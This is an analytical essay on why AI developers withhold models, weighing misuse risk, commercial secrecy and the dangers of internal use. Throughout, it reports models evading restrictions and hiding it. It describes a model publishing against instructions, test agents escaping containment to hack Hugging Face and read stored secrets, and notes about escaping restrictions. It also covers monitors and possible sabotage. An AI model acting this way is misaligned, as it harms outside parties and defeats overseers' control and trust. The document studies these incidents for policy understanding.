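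But switching a model off only prevents further use. Someone who has already used it to find a flaw still knows about that flaw. A rival that has collected enough of its answers can still train another model on them. This practice, called distillation, is one of the uses that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. The longer a model has been on sale, the more withdrawing it hurts the company and its customers. Anthropic objected to recalling a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would, if made a general rule, halt almost all new releases. In its view, the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find too.

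Anthropic had withheld a model on safety grounds in April, but in June it resisted a government that wanted to withhold one for the same reason. The two positions are compatible because the April model lacked Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they follow a transparent legal process. Still, the dispute suggests that developers can delay a launch much more easily than they can reverse one, which is a good reason to be careful before release.

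### What limited access achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. They were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

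By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That is a substantial benefit from a model the public could not use. But a flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that people could not check, report and patch flaws as fast as the model found them.

Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers and publishing the details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 20 August, ten weeks after the public release of Fable 5. Anthropic therefore did not wait for defenders to finish repairing the software before releasing Fable 5. After the release, protection depended heavily on the model's safeguards.

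Limited access also left out most of the people who could have used the help. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but by June about 200 organisations had them or were about to get them. The company replied that it had chosen partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but those fixes don't protect software the hospital wrote itself.

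Mythos Preview provided almost no benefit outside cybersecurity. It was also much better than earlier models at software engineering and research assistance, but the terms of access did not allow those uses, so a biologist who wanted help with an experiment had to wait for Fable.

### What Anthropic disclosed, and what came next

Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model without general release. It covers test results, the reasons for withholding the model and some failures. Anthropic had made an early version available for internal use on 24 February, after its first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage the company's own systems. In rare cases, early versions got around restrictions and appeared to hide that they had done so. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated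 that this less than doubled the overall pace of its research.

The card describes the training data only briefly. Anthropic listed public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, without giving quantities. It also declined to describe the research advances behind the model's improvement, though it told outside reviewers more. Anthropic disclosed little more when it released the successors. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. The argument from misuse explains why Anthropic restricted use of the model, but withholding details such as the number of parameters requires a further argument.

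Mythos Preview never became the public product. Partners got Mythos 5 as an upgrade in June, followed by Mythos 5.1. In the system card for Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, Anthropic described their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger programme with three tiers of access for security professionals. An emergency measure for one model had become a standing system that places fewer restrictions on vetted users than on the public.

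### Withholding findings as well as models

A company may also have to decide whether to publish what a model has discovered. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

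In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

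The claim that a release is hard to undo is strongest here, because a company can switch off a model but can't take back a mathematical method once people know it. The only lasting protection is to replace the affected cryptography, which is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Secrecy also hurts defenders, because they don't know which of their systems are most exposed. The companies can answer that defenders should move to the new standards whichever algorithms are weak. That is only a partial answer for a bank with thousands of systems, which has to decide where to start. The public can't verify the discovery either, though Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that it is new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic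 to pause AI cryptography research*.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, reportedly went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story, based on unnamed sources, which said the agency made the request weeks earlier. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account, also without naming sources, and adds that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

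A pause would stop researchers from making discoveries at all, a bigger step than keeping them secret. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argue that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Both concerns are reasonable, since research creates something to steal, but without it defenders might learn of a weakness only when someone uses it against them.

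VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models, but he does not name them. If he is right, the government may have made some of the decisions that appear to reflect a company's own caution.

### Keeping models internal for good

In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm* that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Some of them wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills attributes this to more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. They told her that the newest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. She also reports that the Claude model behind the Riemann hypothesis proof was an unreleased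 research version, which the announcement had left unclear.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, so the debate is probably real. But the sources are described only as people who know about the debate, and readers cannot tell how many of them favour either proposal or which models they have in mind. OpenAI said on the record that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic, also on the record, said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

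Anthropic's reply points to a gap in the case for permanent withholding. Keeping a model inside the company deals with most of the risk that users will misuse it, at least until someone steals it or a rival builds another. But if the worry is that nobody can control the model, that includes the company's own staff, and the argument leads towards not training it. The sources appear to have had both worries. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one compromise under discussion is to give outsiders access through business, scientific and mathematical products that do not expose a model's full abilities.

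### How to tell whether safety was the real reason

A company that withholds a model for safety may have other motives. Scarce computing power could also explain the decision to withhold Mythos, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for the company's next one. Anthropic's wording allows for more than one reason. The system card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cyber abilities, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues call its skill at building exploits "one of our primary motivations" in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

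A rule written before the model existed, such as a commitment to withhold any model that passed a certain test, would be good evidence because outsiders could check whether this one had passed. Anthropic had no such rule for Mythos Preview. The company said in the system card that its decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, but outsiders had no fixed standard for judging the decision.

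The timing of a release can also indicate why the company held the model back. If the reason was safety, the release should follow an improvement in safeguards, and the company should be able to show test results from before and after. A release prompted by a rival's launch or a delivery of new chips would suggest another motive. Fable 5 came with a new safeguard and weeks of testing, which fits the safety explanation, although Anthropic's statement a week earlier that such safeguards did not exist somewhat weakens this evidence. Anthropic also kept restricting the dangerous abilities after it began selling the rest of the model, which supports the safety explanation.

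The best evidence of why Anthropic withheld the model would be internal documents from before the April announcement, reviewed by an outside evaluator. These would include the cyber test results, the forecasts of available computing power and the record of who argued for what. If the forecasts showed that Anthropic could have served the public, and it still withheld the model because of the test results, then safety was the deciding reason. If they showed that it lacked the chips to sell the model widely, it would have had to hold the model back anyway, and the decision would reveal little about how much it was willing to give up for safety.

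## The case for secrecy to protect a lead, computing power and trade secrets

Commercial interests can explain secrecy unrelated to misuse, such as keeping a harmless model in-house because it is good at research. Some commercial reasons justify withholding the model and others justify withholding facts about its training, so a company that cites "competition" in general may be hiding more than its reasons justify.

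### The value of a model that rivals lack

A model that speeds up AI research helps its developer build the next model sooner, even if no one pays to use it. If the developer sells it to everyone, rivals speed up too, and the developer gains no advantage over them. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) conclude that companies have a strong incentive to keep such models internal, and that this incentive will grow as the models get better at research. They are policy researchers reasoning about incentives, and they quote no company that gives this reason.

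Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote on X on 5 September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would ship some products about six months earlier than planned. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post. Sottiaux was promoting a model that had gone on sale two days earlier, and a product schedule is a loose measure of productivity. He also did not say that OpenAI had delayed the release to keep the advantage.

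Anthropic described something similar to investors in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, which it published in October 2026. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. A company can do this and also sell the same models to customers. Both companies have said that using their own models is a great advantage, but the claim that they hold models back to preserve it is an inference by outsiders.

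Where this reason applies, it justifies withholding access to the model for as long as rivals have nothing comparable. It doesn't justify withholding much else, since a rival that learns how many parameters a model has still can't use it.

### How much the agents speed up research

The value of the lead depends on how much the models speed up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

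Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the agents produced more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. Kahn misread this figure, which measures how long the agents ran, so a failed run counts as much as a successful one. An agent that watches a training run all night logs at least a full workday, even if nothing happens.

Even if every agent-hour were useful, research would not speed up in proportion, because some of the work still moves at human speed. Suppose agents make a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leave the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

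S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If agents do half the work ten times faster, research overall goes about 1.8 times faster. If they do that half instantly, it goes twice as fast, and adding more agents doesn't speed it up further. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and it names computing power as another limit. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

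In November OpenAI published an update to its *Research acceleration*. Agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day.

The update also allows a rough comparison of runtime with progress. According to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agent time per researcher had grown elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability, leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. Progress was thus about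 17% faster, with eleven times as much agent work per researcher.

That comparison probably understates the effect, because the work agents did in October will show up in models released months later, and progress might have slowed without the agents. METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher, about twice the pace of a year before. But the OpenAI figures do show that 3.1 agent-workdays doesn't mean research is going three times as fast, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also cautions that more activity doesn't establish faster science.

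A survey in the November update is better evidence of what the agents are worth. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Nobody had to make the trade, so the answers may overstate the agents' value. Still, researchers fight hard for computing power, and if they would give up nearly a third of it to keep the agents, OpenAI has a real advantage over a company without them. Staff also reported that the key ideas behind Astra had come mostly from people, which suggests that the agents mainly help researchers test and build their own ideas.

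### Customers and long runs need the same chips

A model that works for days occupies chips that could be serving customers. Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had cancelled products, including its video generator, Sora. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher uses about $600,000 of AI in a working year of 250 days. That figure is based on customer prices, so it is higher than what OpenAI pays to provide the AI. But if the chips would otherwise have served customers, it is roughly the revenue OpenAI gives up.

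Chips that one model doesn't use rarely sit idle. In August OpenAI restricted research on Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips used for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Those were research workloads, but if a company kept a costly model off the market, its other products and its researchers would presumably get the chips.

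Brockman was explaining why OpenAI dropped products, and he did not say that it withholds research models for lack of chips. The claim that a company has withheld a model for that reason comes from outsiders. For example, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) thought Anthropic probably lacked the chips to serve Mythos Preview widely.

A shortage of computing power is a weak reason to withhold a model completely, because a company can raise the price instead. A university that wants a week-long run on one hard problem might pay a great deal for it. Usage limits and waiting lists can also ration the model while still giving outsiders some access. A shortage is no reason to withhold facts about the model, since publishing its size or failure rate uses almost no computing power.

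### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, the copying that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, requires only an account. The rival collects the model's answers *y* to a large number of requests *x*, then adjusts its own model's parameters θ to make those answers as likely as possible, which means minimising

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the rival's model gives answer *y* to request *x*. The original developer had to find good behaviour by trial and error. The copier starts with worked examples, which is much cheaper.

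Long-running models are especially attractive to copy. The developer may have had only a single reward at the end of each run to learn from, but a copier with the record of a successful run can train on every step. The copier therefore saves more when the developer spent more on discovering how to finish long tasks.

But a developer can make copying harder without withholding the model. Codex users already receive only a summary of the raw reasoning, so a copier can see what the agent did but not most of the thinking behind it. A company can also limit how much each customer uses and ban accounts that appear to be collecting answers to copy the model. The risk of copying therefore justifies hiding raw reasoning, but it justifies withholding the model only when these defences are too weak. It isn't a strong reason to hide the model's size or the computing power used to train it, because knowing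 them doesn't help a copier collect answers.

It is hard to tell how much of rivals' progress comes from copying. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Copying could help explain such a short gap, but so could published research and good engineers working independently.

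### Training methods and theft

Because a training method is an idea, a rival that reads a full description can use it without copying or stealing anything. Selling a model doesn't reveal the method, because customers see the model's answers but not the rewards or data used to train it. Fear of imitation is therefore a reason to withhold facts about training, but not the model itself.

This is also the commercial reason OpenAI has come closest to stating outright. In its September post, it promised to keep reporting on its research while balancing "the need to protect security and proprietary information". Brockman declined to discuss Astra's "internal details and architectures" but volunteered that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 chips. Outsiders can't work out the total computing power from that number without knowing how long and how efficiently the chips ran.

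Some of the facts that developers withhold would help a rival much more than others. A description of the reward signals used to train a model to work for a week could save a competitor months. Knowing the total computing power used in training would help it estimate costs, which is useful but much less so. A list of the problems on which OpenAI's model failed in October would reveal hardly anything about how to build one. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to withhold the reward signals, a debatable reason to withhold the computing total and a poor reason to withhold the list of failures.

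Thieves can take the trained model itself, in the form of its weights, or the methods behind it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, rates the leading companies' defences as roughly good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not hostile states. It also lists several lapses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company announced its limited-access programme. Anthropic has warned investors that states might go after information about its models and that spies might apply for jobs there under false names, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, but the lapses suggest that this one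 is serious.

A fair argument for keeping training methods secret is that knowing them makes stolen weights more useful. The weights alone give a thief one model, which will be out of date within a year, but a thief who also knows how the company made it can build the next one.

Withholding a model from the public does much less to prevent theft, because the weights sit on the company's computers whether or not customers can use the model. Keeping the group of users small helps a little, since the April breach shows that each additional user adds some risk. But Delaney and Acharya point out that a state hoping to match the leading companies has to steal their internal models, because by the time a model is public, the companies already have better ones. The further an internal model is ahead of the public ones, the more it is worth stealing. The risk of theft is a reason to spend more on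 security, especially for models nobody outside the company has seen.

### What voters and policymakers cannot see

Delaney and Acharya also make the main objection to commercial secrecy, which is that it could widen the gap between what companies have and what the public knows about. As AI does more of the work of building AI, companies gain more from keeping their best models internal, and they may never release some important ones. Legislators would then write rules for the models they can see, and voters would judge AI by the products on their phones, while a few companies planned around much more capable models.

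In METR's May figures, the companies' internal models could complete tasks two to three times as long as the best public models could, at 80% reliability. Few people control these internal models. According to thezvi's account of the filing, a single share controlled by Anthropic's founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, although a separate trust will choose most of the board.

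OpenAI accepts much of this objection. It wrote in September that advanced AI "must be democratically governed" and that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading companies. Brockman told Stratechery that it was very important for such abilities not to be "locked up forever in a small number of labs".

The objection is partly that outsiders don't know what internal models can do, and partly that only the company has the power that comes from using them. A company can fix most of the first problem without releasing anything, by reporting what its internal models can do and how much they speed up its work. OpenAI's research figures are a start, though the company chose what to measure and when to publish. Reporting doesn't fix the second problem, because the company is still the only one that can use the model. Delaney and Acharya don't call for releasing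 the models. They want governments to know about them and help protect them, and they think the months before a release can give society time to prepare. Theirs is therefore a strong argument against keeping a model's abilities secret, but a much weaker one against keeping the model internal for a while.

### Whether the lead is temporary

Defenders of commercial secrecy can reply that no lead lasts long and that the money it brings pays for safety work. Recent models did reach the public fairly quickly:

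| Model | Inside the company by | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | six to seven months |
| Claude Mythos class | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | at least 33 days |

The GPT-4 dates come from Brockman's interview and are measured from the end of training. The Claude model released to the public was Fable 5, a later model of the same class as Mythos Preview. The Astra row starts with OpenAI's August announcement of ten mathematical results and ends with the release date in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Staff may have had the model before the August announcement, since OpenAI has said only that it reached them "weeks before launch".

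Commercial pressure helps keep these delays short, because a company that withheld its best model for a year would lose customers to competitors. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* quotes Anthropic's draft filing as calling for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. TechCentral's *Anthropic weighs new model launch to blunt OpenAI's Astra surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra less than three weeks after OpenAI released it.

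But companies can keep their lead over the public even though no single model stays internal for long. On 28 August, six days before it released Astra, OpenAI began training a better model, the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The four-month gap between open and closed models leaves out the time a closed model spends in internal use, because it is counted from the model's public release. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview would add 15 weeks.

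Liberty asks whether such a lead might even reproduce itself, with each internal model helping to build the next before rivals catch up. The answer depends on the speed-up. If a developer with exclusive use of a model does research *s* times as fast as its rivals for *D* months, it gains

(s − 1) × D

months of extra progress. With three months of exclusive use and research 17% faster, the gain is about two weeks, which rivals could easily make up. If research goes twice as fast, the gain is three months per model, and a few generations of that would be hard to catch. Neither figure measures one company's speed against its rivals', so they only illustrate the range. The claim that leads are temporary looks sound at the lower figure and doubtful at the higher one.

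The evidence that a lead funds safety work is weaker. A withheld model earns nothing from customers, so it can fund safety work only by helping to build products the company sells. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and staff. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. OpenAI's safety and alignment staff logged 77% more work in September than in January, the largest absolute increase of any research area. But the growth accelerated after a security incident in July, which suggests that alarm contributed more than spare revenue.

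Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the need to build defences the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, since the danger comes from the same kind of model. The argument isn't quite circular if the first company to build such a model uses it mainly for defence before others catch up, but that requires the company to use its lead to work on safety instead of on the next model. Pachocki hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

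## The case that internal use is itself a risk

Apollo Research argued in its 2025 primer that once a model can do a company's own work, keeping it from the public leaves much of the danger in place, in a setting outsiders can't observe. The argument challenges the usual assumption of people who defend withholding, which is that a model does less harm inside the company than outside it.

### The argument

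Apollo describes internal use by three features:

- The system itself. A company may run its own copy of a model with fewer safeguards than customers get, and may let it reach more tools, data and computers.
- Privileged access. This is Apollo's term for who may use the model before outsiders can, which might be the whole company, a few teams or only its leaders. The users may also be other AI systems.
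- Privileged application. These users can put the model to work on tasks closed to customers, above all AI research. It might answer the odd question or do the work of an entire team.

Apollo admitted that some of this was speculation, because companies had published very little about how they used their own models. It worried most about two outcomes: a model might secretly pursue aims its developers never intended while helping to build the next model, or a few people in control of a very capable model might gain economic and political power before anyone noticed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to the more ordinary danger that an employee or contractor misuses or steals the model.

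The argument has four premises:

1. Models in internal use have weaker safeguards than models on sale.
2. They can reach more of the company's systems.
3. They help to build their successors.
4. Outsiders get none of the warning signs that public use produces.

Weak safeguards and wide access make harm more likely. A model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults. Without warning signs, outsiders can't protect themselves or press the company to fix anything. In 2025 the case for these risks rested mostly on reasoning about incentives, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents, on consecutive days, that allow a better test.

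### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

The first incident involved the long-running model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. While a limited group of staff used it, the model sometimes acted against instructions in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. In one case, it was working on a public contest and got around a restriction to publish results that staff had told it to share only inside the company. It followed the contest's instructions to publish instead. OpenAI took the entry down quickly, but other entrants had already copied the method, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited its source.

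OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and gave staff a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that evaluates a whole run instead of one action at a time and can halt the run and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

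OpenAI gave no figures for the replay and graded the severity itself. The replay used known failures, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. The weeks of renewed use are better evidence, though OpenAI was again the only observer.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, they had left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers. The models were an unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards.

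The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August. The unreleased model did most of this. CyberScoop quotes the report as describing a model "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", which only a few staff used. OpenAI did not say in its July posts how this model was related to the long-running model.

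OpenAI found that the models had been fixated on solving the test. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence on internal models into means, motive and opportunity, and motive is usually the hardest to establish. In this case, a goal set by the test and a strong tendency to keep trying gave the models enough motive without any hostile aim.

Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

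### Whether the safeguards are weaker

Companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research and testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives these as an example of how internal models differ from the ones on sale. Companies accept the extra risk because the users are employees and an unrestricted model is more useful to them. Apollo adds that a company has less to gain from improving safeguards that no customer will see.

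The Hugging Face test fits this description. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, switched off the filters that block such requests from customers, and chosen not to use the safeguards it built for the long-running model. It had a good reason, since a company has to test a model without safeguards to learn how much harm it could do. But such a test needs stronger containment than ordinary use, and OpenAI's containment failed.

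The gap went beyond this one test. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of its leading models and its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools. The premise therefore seems truer of testing and training than of everyday work by staff. After the pause, a monitor watched the entire run when an employee used the long-running model, but the models in the hacking test did not have that protection.

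OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Companies can choose to strengthen weak safeguards, so this premise could become less true over time, though outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

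### How far the models can reach

An agent that does AI research may have to start training runs on its developer's servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Apollo divides permissions like this into three kinds: reading things such as code and internal research, writing new code, and carrying out actions such as adding that code to the company's systems. In 2025 it found no public evidence of which permissions companies gave their models.

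The August report provides some evidence, though it concerns access that OpenAI never meant to give. Besides entering Hugging Face, the agents got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. A list of permissions therefore shows only the minimum that a model good at hacking can reach. How much more it can reach depends on how well the company has separated its systems. OpenAI says it is now isolating risky work so that a single breach does not give access to the internet or other internal networks.

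Employees could also misuse an internal model. Apollo points out that an employee who can rewrite a model's standing instructions could direct it to serve the employee's own interests. Limiting access to a few staff makes this less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice misuse, especially if those few are the company's leaders. Neither July incident involved a malicious employee, so this concern is still theoretical.

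### Whether internal models shape their successors

Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Current models therefore almost certainly help build the next ones, but it is less clear whether they could control how those models turn out. Transformer describes how a model might quietly alter experimental results or lead researchers down dead ends, and notes that such sabotage would be very hard to detect because nobody knows in advance what an experiment should show.

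There is little public evidence that this has happened. The closest example comes from a Reuters report, cited by Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of the company's restrictions. OpenAI wrote in September that its people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. That limits how far a model can steer research, but it protects less against a model that distorts the results those people rely on.

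OpenAI's investigation found a more ordinary way for a fault to spread. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. A later model trained on the same tasks with the same rewards could pick up the same habit, even if no earlier model had tried to influence it. This supports the premise more convincingly than sabotage does, because it requires only that the company fail to notice a faulty reward.

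Internal models can also make their successors safer. OpenAI argues that a system able to do AI research could also do safety research, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. But the people doing that work would then rely on models to check other models, so a fault in the model doing the checking would matter more.

Kwon and Casper conclude from this that the public has a stake in how companies use models it may never see, even if every product on sale is safe. Internal use comes "upstream" of public products, because a company's best models affect what it builds next and how soon.

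### Whether outsiders get any warning

When a model is on sale, outsiders learn about its faults from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders have no such sources when a model is used only internally, so they learn only what the company chooses to release. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

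The dates of the Hugging Face incident, as reported by Axios, OpenAI and Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, mostly bear them out:

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue | Nothing |
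| Mid-July | Hugging Face reported a break-in by an AI agent | The break-in, but not whose agent it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | The main facts |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The earlier warnings |

Hugging Face got a warning sign only because the agents were already on its servers. It had begun containing the break-in by the time OpenAI's staff contacted it. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, the public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to learn of them.

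The long-running model's case was similar. Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed the unauthorised publication at least ten weeks after it happened. If so, the incident came before the 20 May announcement, in which OpenAI celebrated the model's proof without mentioning any misbehaviour.

OpenAI also disclosed the details gradually. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had answered few of the safety researchers' questions, which included whether the two models had colluded. OpenAI at first called the unreleased model a "pre-release model". A week later it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had deactivated.

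The table weakens the argument in one respect, though. OpenAI had warning signs in May and June but did not act on them in time, and it wrote in August that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Giving outsiders more information would not have fixed that by itself, although someone with less interest in finishing the test might have read the June alert differently. Internal models do get some outside review, such as the pilot assessment of four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but legal duties to report on models that never reach the market are weak.

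### The dispute over learning from limited use

OpenAI thinks limiting use of the long-running model worked, because a few employees ran into faults that its tests had missed and the company could fix them before giving more people access. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who found the pause encouraging for a different reason, which was that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own research.

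Critics object that people outside the company bore a risk nobody had told them about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face incident was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation but said that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Delangue has since called for a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did.

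The two incidents support different sides. Learning from limited use makes sense if the harm stays inside the company and staff stop the model when something goes wrong. Staff did stop the long-running model, and the only known effect on outsiders was that contestants got a useful method early. In the Hugging Face test, the harm spread to another company, and staff had let the test continue after an alert.

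OpenAI's defence also depends on the assumption that it would otherwise find the same faults after release. That holds for a model it plans to release, but OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so testing it did not protect any customers from it. The benefit has to come from what OpenAI learned about other models, and Hugging Face suffered part of the harm from the testing.

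The critics' case better supports containing models more tightly and warning outsiders sooner, which a company can do without releasing anything. It doesn't mean that a company should skip internal use and release a model straight away, since that would expose far more people to the same faults.

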